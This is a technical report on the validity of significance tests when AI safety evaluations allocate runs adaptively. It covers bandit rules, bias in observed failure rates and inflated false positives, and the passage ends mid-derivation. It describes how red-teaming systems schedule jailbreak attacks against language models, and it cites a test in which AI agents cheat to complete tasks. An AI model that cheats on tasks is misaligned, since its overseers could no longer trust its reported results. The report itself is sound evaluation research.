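# Statistical validity of failure-rate comparisons when safety evaluations are allocated adaptively

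## How adaptive safety evaluation works and what it compares

In an adaptive safety evaluation of an AI model, early results decide where later tests go. For example, a team testing how a language model behaves under attack tries a range of prompts, then uses more of its remaining tests on the ones that draw harmful answers. This finds failures faster. But the standard formulas for comparing two failure rates assume that the number of tests in each group does not depend on the results, and in an adaptive evaluation it partly does. Whether an ordinary significance test can still be trusted therefore depends on how the team allocated its tests.

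Evaluation results help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The security firm Gray Swan compares rival models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. On its test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The failure rates of two versions of the same model may be much closer, in which case the evaluator needs a statistical test that can distinguish a real difference from chance.

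### Runs, arms and a fixed budget

A *run* is one test of a model on one prompt. It scores 1 if the model fails, for instance by giving a harmful answer, and 0 if it does not. The evaluator divides the runs among *arms*, which may be model variants, single prompts or families of attacks. Each arm $k$ has an unknown true failure rate $p_k$, which the evaluator estimates by the observed rate $\hat p_k = F_k/n_k$, where $F_k$ is the number of failures in $n_k$ runs. The *gap* between two arms is the difference between their true failure rates. When the gap is zero, the rate they share is the *common failure rate*.

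Runs cost money, so evaluations have a budget. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a typical case. Its red team, which attacks models on purpose to find their weaknesses, has a library of 30 known attacks. Trying all 30 on every harmful request, against every model and defence, would cost too much, so the main experiments allow five attempts per request.

One reason to direct more attempts to where failures have already appeared is that the failures are useful in themselves. A safety team can feed successful attacks back into training, as Zymet, Luo and colleagues note in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), and against a well-defended model a random search finds few of them. A team that only wants accurate estimates may also end up testing failure-prone arms more often. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026)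 split a fixed number of queries over prompt-response pairs and send more of them to the pairs whose scores vary most. With 0/1 scores, the variance of a single run is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.02 for an arm that fails on 2% of runs and 0.21 for one that fails on 30%. As long as failure rates stay below one half, a rule that favours high variance therefore also favours arms that fail more often.

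### Four sampling rules

A *sampling rule* uses the results so far to set the probability of testing each arm in the next run. This probability is the arm's *propensity* for that run. Most rules in use come from research on multi-armed bandits, where a gambler looks for the slot machine with the highest payoff. In red-teaming, the payoff is a model failure, so the "best" arm is the one with the highest failure rate.

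Suppose that after 100 runs arm A has failed 18 times out of 50 and arm B 12 times out of 50.

*Epsilon-greedy* tests the arm with the highest observed failure rate most of the time, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ picks an arm at random. With $K$ arms, Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, write the propensities as

$$\pi_k = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } k \text{ has the highest } \hat p_k,\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

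At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A gets 0.95 and B gets 0.05. The size of the lead doesn't affect these values, so a lead of one failure would have given the same result as a lead of six.

*Softmax* makes the size of the lead count. Its formula is

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{\hat p_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\hat p_j/\tau}},$$

where the "temperature" $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule reacts. Near zero it behaves like a pure greedy rule, and at very high values it splits the runs evenly. With $\tau = 0.1$, A gets a propensity of 0.77.

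An *upper confidence bound* rule (UCB) adds a bonus for arms with few runs, on the reasoning that a little-tested arm might be worse than it looks. After $t$ runs, the simplest version tests

$$\text{the arm } k \text{ with the largest } \hat p_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}.$$

With 50 runs on each arm, the bonuses are equal and the rule picks A. If A kept failing at 36%, its bonus would shrink, and the rule would switch to B after about 45 more runs. The choice is deterministic, so every propensity is 0 or 1, which rules out inverse-propensity weighting, a correction that divides by the propensity. Van den Akker, Werker and Zhou (2025), in *Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference*, pass a similar index through a softmax, so every arm keeps some chance of being chosen.

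*Thompson sampling* works from a probability distribution over each arm's failure rate. In the version that *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes for 0/1 outcomes, every arm starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With failures of the model as the payoff, each failure adds one to the first parameter and each run without a failure adds one to the second. Before every run the rule draws one value per arm and tests the arm with the largest draw:

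$$\theta_k \sim \text{Beta}(1+F_k,\; 1+n_k-F_k), \qquad \text{test the arm with the largest } \theta_k.$$

An arm's propensity is then the probability that its draw is the highest, about 0.90 for A in the example. The starting distribution can also include earlier knowledge, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives each arm its own starting parameters. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, an attack that worked at rate $p$ in the past starts from Beta$(5p+1,\,5(1-p)+1)$, as if the evaluator had already seen five runs of it. The scheduler then ranks all 30 attacks by their draws and works down the list.

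### Two systems that allocate this way

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treats ten attack styles as ten arms. A selection rule picks a style, a safety classifier labels the target model's reply safe or unsafe, and the rule uses that label to make its next choice. The paper tests two rules, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a UCB rule. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, epsilon-greedy sent 75.7% of its queries to a single style. The UCB rule also chose that style most often, but for only 17.2% of its queries. Under epsilon-greedy, several of the other styles each got around 1% of the queries, which is what random picks alone would give them ($\varepsilon/K = 0.01$) and provides little evidence about their failure rates.

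Ziakas and colleagues suggest reading these shares as a diagnosis of where each model is weak. That is risky because the shares also depend on the allocation rule and on chance results in the early runs. On GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy gave 71.3% of its queries to a style that received 10.3% under UCB. The style that UCB used most, at 34.7%, received 5.7% under epsilon-greedy.

Zymet and colleagues work with a far larger set of options. Their system builds each attack instruction from a stock of collected texts, and combinations of three texts alone number more than 8 trillion. That is too many to tally individually, so a small neural network predicts how likely a combination is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. On each trial, the system draws 500 random candidates, samples a score for each, as in Thompson sampling, and tests the one with the highest score. Once a combination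 succeeds, it drops out of later trials, so the system never settles on one arm and has to apply what it learns to similar texts.

Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random selection produced failures in 8.8% of trials. The adaptive rule produced failures in 15.5% in a setting that favoured exploration and 45.0% in one that favoured exploitation. On Mistral-7B the figures were 25.2%, 36.3% and 56.7%. Llama-3-70B was the same model in all three of its conditions, so the rise from 8.8% to 45.0% comes from the choice of tests. A raw failure rate from an adaptive search therefore does not measure a model's safety unless one also knows how the search chose its tests.

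### The ordinary t-test and the assumption behind it

To compare two arms, most analysts would reach for the two-sample t-statistic. It divides the observed difference by an estimate of its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A} + \dfrac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}}.$$

The *null distribution* of a statistic is its distribution when the gap is zero. If the evaluator fixes $n_A$ and $n_B$ in advance and both are large, the null distribution of $T$ is close to the standard normal curve, because each observed rate is an average of many independent scores. A standard normal quantity falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time, so an analyst who declares a gap whenever $|T|$ exceeds 1.96 will wrongly declare one in about 5% of evaluations where no gap exists. This percentage is the *false-positive rate*. With 500 runs per arm and failure rates near 30%,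 the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and an observed difference of 5.7 points or more counts as significant.

The terms under the square root come from the standard result that the average of $n$ independent scores with variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. For an experiment with several arms, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) derives the corresponding error of an arm's average, assuming that the sampling and stopping rules are independent of the outcomes. Adaptive allocation breaks this assumption. Once the rule has picked arm A, the model still fails with probability $p_A$ whatever happened before. But the counts $n_A$ and $n_B$ now depend on earlier scores, which are also used to compute $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$.

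Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, make the same distinction. Inference usually relies on the normal approximation when experimenters fix the allocation and the stopping time in advance, but the approximation can fail when either depends on the data. Van den Akker and colleagues add that, in general, adaptive sampling biases an arm's observed average, and that even with a very large budget the t-statistic in general no longer follows the standard normal distribution. Some adaptive rules are exceptions and do no harm.

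### Three different questions

An evaluator may ask whether two arms have different failure rates, what the average failure rate is over a set of prompts, or whether any arm's failure rate exceeds some limit. The same runs can be good evidence for one of these questions and poor evidence for another.

The t-test is the ordinary tool for testing whether two arms have different failure rates. When the rates are similar, the test works best with an even split of runs. With 1,000 runs and rates near 30%, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 percentage points for a 500/500 split and 4.8 for a 900/100 split, even if the evaluator chose the split before the first run. An adaptive rule that allocates most runs to one arm therefore makes the estimated difference less precise, separately from its effect on the null distribution.

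The average over a *prompt pool*, a fixed and finite set of prompts, is a different quantity. If a pool has 100 prompts, of which 90 fail on 2% of runs and ten fail on 50%, its average failure rate is 6.8%. A rule that sends half its runs to the ten bad prompts will record failures on about 26% of runs. Even when the testing is done correctly, this raw share gives the bad prompts five times their proper weight. Gray Swan avoids this in its cheating test by reporting the mean of 25 scenarios. Its public attack competitions, where participants write the attempts themselves, instead report breaks per attempt, which ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models in November 2026.

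A developer who will not release a model if, say, any attack family works more than 5% of the time needs to know whether any arm exceeds that threshold. Adaptive search is most useful for this question because runs on harmless arms are largely wasted. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measures something similar, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the first five attempts succeeds. The highest observed rate can mislead because it is partly due to luck. If ten arms all have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 50 runs, the chance that at least one shows a rate of 12% or more is about one in three.

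### A running example

Comparing two arms is the simplest case in which adaptive allocation causes problems. A small variant of the "explore-then-commit" experiment that Bibaut and Kallus use is enough to show this. The experimenter splits the early runs evenly and then favours whichever arm is ahead.

Two variants of a model, A and B, both fail on 30% of runs. The gap is zero, so any test that declares a difference has produced a false positive. The budget is 1,000 runs, and the evaluator spends the first 100 evenly, 50 on each variant. Let $U$ be the early difference in failure rates divided by its standard error:

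$$U = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{50} + \dfrac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{50}}},$$

where both observed rates come from those first 100 runs. If $|U|$ is at most 1, the evaluator splits the other 900 runs evenly as well. If $|U|$ is greater than 1, each of the 900 goes with probability 0.99 to the variant that has failed more by then, and with probability 0.01 to the other.

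With observed rates near 30%, the early standard error is about 9 percentage points, so it takes a lead of at least five failures to shift the allocation. If A had failed 18 times and B 12 times, $U$ would be 1.32, and A would receive about 891 of the remaining runs and B about nine.

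## When the t-test stays normal and when it does not

In the running example, the first 100 scores determine whether the evaluator finishes with 500 runs on each variant or with about 941 on one and 59 on the other. The textbook argument for the t-test does not allow run counts to depend on the scores in this way. A more general argument does, as long as the counts become predictable when the budget is large. Under several common allocation rules, the counts become predictable when the two arms clearly differ but not when they are equal. This is a problem for a significance test because its false-positive rate is defined for equal arms.

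### A central limit theorem for adaptive data

The ordinary central limit theorem covers sums of independent scores, but scores in an adaptive evaluation are not independent. However the rule picks the next arm, though, the score minus that arm's true failure rate is still zero on average, given everything seen so far. Statisticians call a sequence of such differences a *martingale difference sequence*. A gambler's winnings in a fair game have the same property, because she can change her stake after every round but her expected gain on the next bet is always zero.

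The *martingale central limit theorem* gives conditions under which the sum of such a sequence is still approximately normal. The version that Bibaut and Kallus state requires the largest single term to become negligible and the sum of the squared terms, suitably scaled, to approach a fixed number. Adaptive sampling can violate the second condition, which requires the total amount of noise to be predictable in advance. A gambler who raises her stakes after an early win violates it in the same way. Over many evenings, her winnings mix low-stakes and high-stakes results, and a mixture of normal curves with different spreads is not normal.

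For the observed failure rate of an arm $k$, the amount of noise depends on the number of runs. Let $n_k^*$ be some number that does not depend on the scores. Then

$$\sqrt{n_k}\,(\hat p_k-p_k)=\sqrt{\frac{n_k^*}{n_k}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k^*}}\sum_{\text{runs on arm }k}(\text{score}-p_k).$$

Each run on the arm adds $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k^*$ to the variance of the second factor, so the total is $p_k(1-p_k)\,n_k/n_k^*$. If $n_k/n_k^*$ approaches 1, this total approaches the constant $p_k(1-p_k)$, the first factor also approaches 1, and the theorem applies.

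This condition is *stability*, which Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei introduced in 1982. As *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines it for bandit rules, a rule is stable if every arm has a non-random sequence $n_k^*$ such that, as the budget grows,

$$\frac{n_k}{n_k^*}\to 1 \text{ in probability}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_k^*\to\infty.$$

The target $n_k^*$ may depend on the unknown failure rates, and the evaluator does not need to know it. An allocation rule is stable if repeating the whole evaluation would produce nearly the same counts. For example, a rule that always ends near 70:30 is stable, but one that ends at 90:10 half the time and 10:90 the other half is unstable, however large the budget. Under a stable rule, the standardized errors of the arms approach independent standard normal variables, so the t-test works as if the evaluator had fixed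 the counts beforehand.

Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, call stability sufficient and nearly necessary for normality. The explore-then-commit experiment from Bibaut and Kallus shows that stability is not strictly necessary. If its two arms have the same mean, chance decides which one gets most of the later runs, so neither count is predictable. Each arm's average is still normal in the limit if the early phase, which splits runs evenly, takes up a vanishing share of the budget (for instance, if its length is the square root of the budget). The early scores that influenced the later allocation then carry almost no weight in the final averages. If the early phase takes half the budget, those scores keep substantial weight, and normality fails.

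### Why a gap of zero is the hard case

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies rules that choose a propensity for each batch of runs from the results of earlier batches. The paper fixes the number of batches and lets the batches grow. It also keeps the propensities away from 0 and 1, for instance between 0.05 and 0.95, so that neither arm drops out.

If the two arms' failure rates differ, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a batched upper-confidence-bound rule all produce stable counts, and the ordinary difference in averages is normal in large samples. For example, under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$, 25 equal batches and an even split in the first batch, the arm with the higher failure rate ends up with $(0.5+24\times0.95)/25$, or about 93%, of the runs. If the failure rates are equal, each arm's share of the runs does not converge to a fixed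 value.

Two identical arms are the harder case because a larger first batch doesn't make the allocation more predictable. When the failure rates differ, enlarging the batch makes it more certain that the arm with the higher rate is ahead. When the rates are equal, one arm is still ahead by luck. The observed difference shrinks as the batch grows, but its standard error shrinks at the same pace, so their ratio stays as random as before. Under epsilon-greedy, arm A then gets a propensity of 0.95 in half of all evaluations and 0.05 in the other half. Under Thompson sampling, the computed probability that A has the higher rate converges to a uniform distribution, so it is as likely to be near 10% as near 50% or 90%. With a gap, this probability goes to 0 or 1.

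Zhang and colleagues prove that under Thompson sampling, the t-statistic for a difference in averages can have a non-normal limit with only two batches. This happens when the first batch is split evenly, the scores have normal noise, and the true difference is zero. The theorem doesn't include the size of the departure from normality, but calculating it from the limit formula gives a variance of about 1.05 instead of 1 when propensities are bounded between 0.05 and 0.95. That departure is small, but the rule adapts only once in this case.

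In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the allocation adapts more often. One set uses 25 batches of 100 runs and two arms with the same mean and normal noise. The resulting test statistics do not follow the standard normal curve. A second set uses batches of 25, allocation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and 100,000 repetitions. In this set, the ordinary t-test at the 5% level produces false positives more than 5% of the time. To compare its power fairly with that of other methods, Zhang and colleagues had to replace the usual cutoff with one estimated by simulation. Their remedy is to standardize each batch separately before combining them.

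The problem at zero gap extends to small non-zero gaps, which matters because two versions of a model may never have exactly the same failure rate. A third set of simulations used Thompson sampling over 25 batches, with propensities between 0.05 and 0.95, and varied both the gap and the batch size. When the gap was small relative to the noise in a single run, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap less than 95% of the time. For any batch size, some non-zero gap is too small for the allocation rule to detect reliably, and at that gap the statistic behaves much as it does at zero. The large-sample guarantee is true for non-zero gaps, but it gives no single budget that is large enough for all of them.

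### The running example worked through

The running example shows where the extra false positives come from. The figures below come from a large-sample calculation made for this report. It treats averages as normally distributed and standard errors as known, which is only roughly right for a variant with 59 runs.

As before, $U$ is the early difference in standard errors. With $m=50$ early runs per variant, the final t-statistic is

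$$T = dU+\sqrt{1-d^2}\,N,\qquad d^2=\frac{m}{2}\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right),$$

where $N$ is a standard normal variable independent of $U$. It collects the later scores and whatever $U$ leaves out of the early ones, namely the total number of early failures across both variants.

$d$ is the correlation between the early and final differences. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run. For a given split, the early difference has variance $2\sigma^2/m$ and the final difference has variance $\sigma^2(1/n_A+1/n_B)$. Each variant's early average has weight $m/n_k$ in its final average, so the covariance of the two differences is also $\sigma^2(1/n_A+1/n_B)$. Dividing this covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives $d$.

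With an even split, $d^2=25\,(1/500+1/500)=0.10$. With a split of 941 to 59, $d^2=25\,(1/941+1/59)=0.45$. In the second case, 50 of the less-tested variant's 59 runs come from the early phase, so the later runs do little to dilute chance results from that phase.

For any single value of $d$, the statistic is standard normal, since the variances $d^2$ and $1-d^2$ add up to 1. But this evaluator's $d$ varies, and it is large in exactly those evaluations where $U$ is far from zero. The variance of $T$ is

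$$1+E\left[d^2(U^2-1)\right]\approx 1+(0.45-0.10)\times0.484\approx1.17,$$

where 0.484 is the contribution of evaluations with $|U|>1$ to the average of $U^2-1$. The false-positive rate at the usual cutoff of 1.96 is about 6.7% instead of 5%.

The table compares this rule with two alternatives that always end with the same pair of counts. It separates evaluations with a large early difference from the rest.

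| Final split | False positives when $\lvert U\rvert>1$ (32% of evaluations) | False positives when $\lvert U\rvert\le1$ (68%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 500/500 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Always 941/59 | 12.1% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Running example | 12.1% | 4.2% | 6.7% |

An early difference carries over into the final result under every rule, so false positives are more common after a large early difference. With a constant split, evaluations that start with a small difference offset this by producing fewer false positives. The running example lacks this offset because it switches to the 941/59 split only after a large early difference, when that split produces most of its false positives, and uses the even split otherwise.

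In the second row, which is also adaptive, the evaluator sends 99% of the remaining 900 runs to whichever variant looks worse after the first 100, however small the difference. Each variant ends up with either 941 or 59 runs depending on luck, so the allocation is highly unstable. But $1/n_A+1/n_B$ is the same either way, so $d$ never changes and $T$ is normal. The evaluator does lose precision, since the standard error of the difference is 6.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for an even split. A split can therefore be both lopsided and random without invalidating the test. In the running example, the harm comes from final sample sizes that make the comparison less precise when the early difference is large.

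The same reasoning applies to epsilon-greedy with two equal batches when the first is split evenly. The leader always gets the same share of the second batch, so the t-statistic for the gap is normal in large samples. The non-normal limits that Zhang and colleagues derive for epsilon-greedy and for their upper-confidence-bound rule concern one arm's average, where it matters which arm got the larger count. From the third batch on, the leader can change, so the final split depends on the scores and this argument no longer shows that the t-statistic is normal.

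In the running example, a nominal 95% interval for the gap still has coverage below 95% when the true gap is small. If the true rates differ by two points, coverage is about 93.4%, almost the same as the 93.3% at a gap of zero, because the early standard error is about nine points and the rule can barely detect the difference. At a gap of nine points, coverage is about 94.5%.

A larger budget helps if the early phase stays the same size. With 100,000 runs and the same first 100, the neglected variant would still get about 1,049 runs. Its early scores would make up a small part of its average, and the variance of $T$ would be about 1.01. This example illustrates the exception from Bibaut and Kallus. Scaling up the early phase along with the budget would remove the benefit.

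The 6.7% figure does not depend on the 30% failure rate, because the rule uses a standardized difference. Translation-invariant rules, which make the same allocations when all outcomes shift by the same amount, have a related advantage in a continuous-time approximation.

### Why observed failure rates come out too low

Adaptive allocation also biases each observed rate individually. In the running example, both variants truly fail on 30% of runs, but each one's observed rate averages about 29.1%. Suppose variant A fails more often than expected early on. It then gets 891 further runs, which pull its average back towards 30%. If it fails less often than expected, it may get only nine further runs, and its average stays low. Under the rule that always splits 99:1, every evaluation has this imbalance, and the shortfall grows to about 1.5 points.

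*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that an arm's observed average is too low in expectation if the number of runs it receives depends on its own scores and the sampling rule meets two conditions. First, if the rule would pick an arm at some observed average, it must also pick that arm at a higher average, all else being equal. Second, when the rule does not pick an arm, that arm's scores must not influence which of the others it picks. With only two arms, the first condition is enough. Greedy rules, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and lil' UCB (a variant of the upper-confidence-bound rule) all meet both conditions.

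This bias makes a treatment in a clinical trial, or an advertisement in an online experiment, look worse than it is. In red-teaming, the reward is a model failure, so the same bias makes every arm look safer than it is, on average over repeated evaluations.

The smallest case, which has an exact solution, tests two arms once each and gives a third run to the arm with the higher score, or to A if they tie. Nie and colleagues find that the average error in the observed rate is $-\tfrac12 p_A(1-p_A)p_B$ for A and $-\tfrac12 p_B(1-p_B)(1-p_A)$ for B, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true rates. If both true rates are 30%, A's observed rate is 3.2 points too low on average and B's is 7.4 points too low. B's error is larger because ties go to A, so there are fewer chances to correct an early score of zero for B.

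Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, use an identity that shows what determines the size. For a fixed total budget it can be written as

$$E[\hat p_k]-p_k=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k,\hat p_k)}{E[n_k]}.$$

The more closely an arm's number of runs follows its observed rate, the larger the bias. The formula is exact, so it holds for small budgets too.

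The bias is worst when the budget is small. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 1 and 0.75 and scores with a standard deviation of 1. After a total of eight runs, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29 under lil' UCB, epsilon-greedy and a purely greedy rule, about as large as the difference between the arms. With five arms and 40 runs, it was between −0.27 and −0.37. Under epsilon-greedy, the bias essentially disappears as the budget grows, because the random picks keep adding runs to every arm. The greedy rule can permanently stop sampling an arm whose early scores were low by chance, and its bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 runs.

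Each arm's observed failure rate is too low when averaged over all evaluations, including those in which the arm had few failures early and was then rarely tested. This is consistent with the earlier point that the highest observed rate in an evaluation tends to be too high, because the arm with the highest rate changes from one evaluation to the next.

The bias largely cancels in a t-test between two arms with equal failure rates. The running example treats the variants symmetrically, so both estimated rates are too low by the same amount on average, and the average difference is still zero. The 99:1 rule produces a larger bias, yet the test still has the correct false-positive rate. The bias does not cancel in a test on a single arm, so when a developer checks whether one attack family's failure rate is below a limit, a pass becomes more likely.

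### Upper-confidence-bound rules at a tie

Kelly Zhang and colleagues (2020) include a UCB rule among those that fail at a gap of zero. Khamaru and Cun-Hui Zhang (2024) proved in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* that UCB is stable even when arms are exactly tied. Both results are correct because the two UCB rules differ in when they update and in how large a bonus they give to little-tested arms.

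The rule in the 2020 counterexample works in two batches. It adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n_k}$ to each arm's observed rate, where $\delta$ stays fixed as the budget grows. After a first batch split evenly between the two arms, their bonuses are almost the same, so the rule selects the arm with the higher observed rate. It then assigns most of the second batch to that arm and cannot revise the allocation afterwards.

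Khamaru and Zhang analyse the rule that updates after every run, with a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_k}$, where $n$ is the total budget. The leader's bonus keeps shrinking, so a lead due to luck does not last. The counts settle where the observed rate plus the bonus is about equal across arms, so arms with the same true rate end up with equal counts.

For arms that differ, the proof gives the limiting counts. If arm $k$'s rate is $\Delta_k$ below the highest one, its count approaches

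$$n_k^*=\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^*}}+\frac{\Delta_k}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}\right)^{-2},$$

with $n^*$ chosen so that the counts add up to the budget. For two arms and 1,000 runs, this works out at about 530 and 470 runs for a gap of one point, 643 and 357 for five points, and 870 and 130 for twenty. The split changes gradually as the gap opens up, whereas a rule that hands a large batch to the leader treats a lead of any size as decisive.

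Khamaru and Zhang simulated two arms, each with mean 0.3 and normal noise, 5,000 times. They found that an arm's standardized average matched the normal curve under UCB but not under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$. In *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) then derived error bounds for finite budgets, assuming normal noise. They conclude that conventional confidence sets remain valid for data that UCB collects.

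This depends on the growing bonus. If the bonus is $q/\sqrt{n_k}$, the rule is stable when $q$ grows faster than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, but Praharaj and Khamaru prove that it is unstable when $q$ stays constant, even if the rule updates after every run. Their proof considers two equal arms. With a probability that does not shrink as the budget grows, one arm's total stays above the other's from a quarter of the way through the budget until the end, so that arm collects at least three quarters of all runs. The result covers nine published rules, including MOSS, which was designed to minimize the worst-case loss of reward. In simulations with two identical arms and 10,000 runs, standard confidence intervals for an arm's mean contained the true mean less often than they should under all nine rules.

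Large batches can cause the same problem even when the bonus grows with the budget. After a large first batch split evenly between the two arms, their bonuses are nearly equal, so the leading arm gets the next batch. An evaluator who uses UCB to assign runs in a few large parallel batches therefore cannot rely on the proofs for the run-by-run rule.

Even under the run-by-run rule, the number of runs given to each arm converges slowly to its target. An approximation that Wang and colleagues derive for normally distributed scores implies that, when both arms fail on 30% of runs, each count has a standard deviation of about 17% of its target at a budget of 1,000 runs and still about 12% at a million. This variation has little effect on the precision of the comparison between the two arms. A split of 587 to 413 increases the variance of the difference by only 3% over an even split.

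The slow convergence matters more for single rates. Wang and colleagues show that for tied arms under standard UCB, the bias relative to the standard error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. With two arms at 30% and 1,000 runs, each observed rate is about 0.25 points too low, compared with 0.9 in the running example. A single top arm has a much smaller bias.

The leading errors in the two tails cancel in a two-sided test of one arm's rate, but not in a one-sided test. Wang and colleagues calculate that a 5% test for whether an arm's mean lies below a given value has a false-positive rate of 6.8% with normal scores, three tied arms, a standard deviation of 0.99 and 1,000 runs. At 10,000 runs the rate is still about 6.6%. The same formula gives about 5.6% for two tied arms at a 30% failure rate and 1,000 runs, if we treat 0/1 scores as normal. A developer would use this test in a safety evaluation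 to show that a failure rate is below a limit, and each extra false positive means declaring an arm safer than it is.

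## Sampling rules that do not react to the common failure rate

When two variants fail equally often, the final number of runs each receives under Thompson sampling and some other rules depends on chance, and the t-statistic may not follow the standard normal curve. An evaluator could instead take the cutoff from the statistic's true null distribution, but that distribution may change with the common failure rate, which the evaluator does not know. A cutoff that gives 5% false positives when both variants fail on 2% of runs might give 7% when both fail on 30%. The common failure rate is a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown quantity that the test is not about but that can change its error rate.

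Van den Akker and colleagues describe a property of sampling rules that removes the common failure rate as a nuisance parameter when there are only two arms. An evaluator can check for this property before the first run, because it depends only on the rule's formula. The proof assumes that the noise in the outcomes does not depend on the failure rate. This is false for 0/1 scores, so binary failures need a further adjustment.

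### Why small gaps decide whether a test is valid

Let $n$ be the total budget and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ the standard deviation of a single run. With an even split, the standard error of the difference between two observed rates is $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. The problems the t-test has when the true rates are equal persist when they differ by up to about this amount.

Gaps of this order, $1/\sqrt n$, are about the smallest the budget can detect. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) explain in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that telling apart two arms whose means differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ runs. At $\Delta\approx1/\sqrt n$, the budget therefore runs out at about the point where the arms would become distinguishable.

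If a calculation holds a non-zero gap fixed while the budget grows, the rule finds the worse arm given enough runs, so the calculation does not describe what happens when the gap is zero or too small to detect reliably. Van den Akker and colleagues instead write the true rate of arm $k$ as $p+m_k/\sqrt n$ and hold $m_k$ fixed. The shrinking gap is a mathematical device that keeps the comparison as hard in the limit as it is at the actual budget, and does not imply that real models become more alike as testing continues. It also makes the calculation useful for studying power, because a test at these gaps may detect the difference but is not certain to.

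Sampling rules differ greatly in this range. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated two identical arms with 0/1 outcomes in 20,000 experiments of 10,000 runs each. Each arm's share of the runs stayed close to one half under the run-by-run UCB rule, but could be anything from almost none to almost all under Thompson sampling. In another simulation, one arm always returned 0.5 and the other returned 0 or 1 with equal probability. The standardized estimate of the gap between their means was close to normal under UCB and clearly non-normal under Thompson sampling.

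### The limiting equations

Wager and Xu (2021), in *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments*, and Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, independently worked out how adaptive experiments behave at this scale. Van den Akker and colleagues build on both papers. Wager and Xu's paper appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Weak signal asymptotics for sequentially randomized experiments*, and later work cites it as Kuang and Wager.

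The equations track two running totals for each arm. Let $s$ be the fraction of the budget spent so far, from 0 to 1. $D_k(s)$ is the number of runs on arm $k$ up to that point, divided by $n$. $R_k(s)$ is the sum of (score $-\,p$) over those runs, divided by $\sqrt n$. As the budget grows, these totals behave like the solution of

$$dD_k=\psi_k\,ds,\qquad dR_k=m_k\psi_k\,ds+\sigma\sqrt{\psi_k}\,dB_k .$$

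Here $\psi_k$ is arm $k$'s current propensity, which the rule computes from the totals so far, and $B_k$ is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The Brownian motions of different arms are independent. Over a small fraction $ds$ of the budget, arm $k$ receives a share $\psi_k\,ds$ of the runs. Those runs raise its total by $m_k\psi_k\,ds$ on average and add noise with variance $\sigma^2\psi_k\,ds$, since every run contributes the same variance.

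Wager and Xu prove that one can also write the second total as

$$R_k(s)=m_kD_k(s)+\sigma\,W_k\big(D_k(s)\big),$$

where $W_k$ is again a Brownian motion. In this form, each arm has a random walk that moves forward only while the evaluator is testing that arm. The sampling rule has no influence on the steps of the walk and controls only how far along it the evaluation gets.

The limit of the t-statistic follows directly. At a gap of zero, $\sigma$ cancels between the numerator and the standard error, leaving

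$$T\;\to\;\frac{W_A(D_A)/D_A-W_B(D_B)/D_B}{\sqrt{1/D_A+1/D_B}},$$

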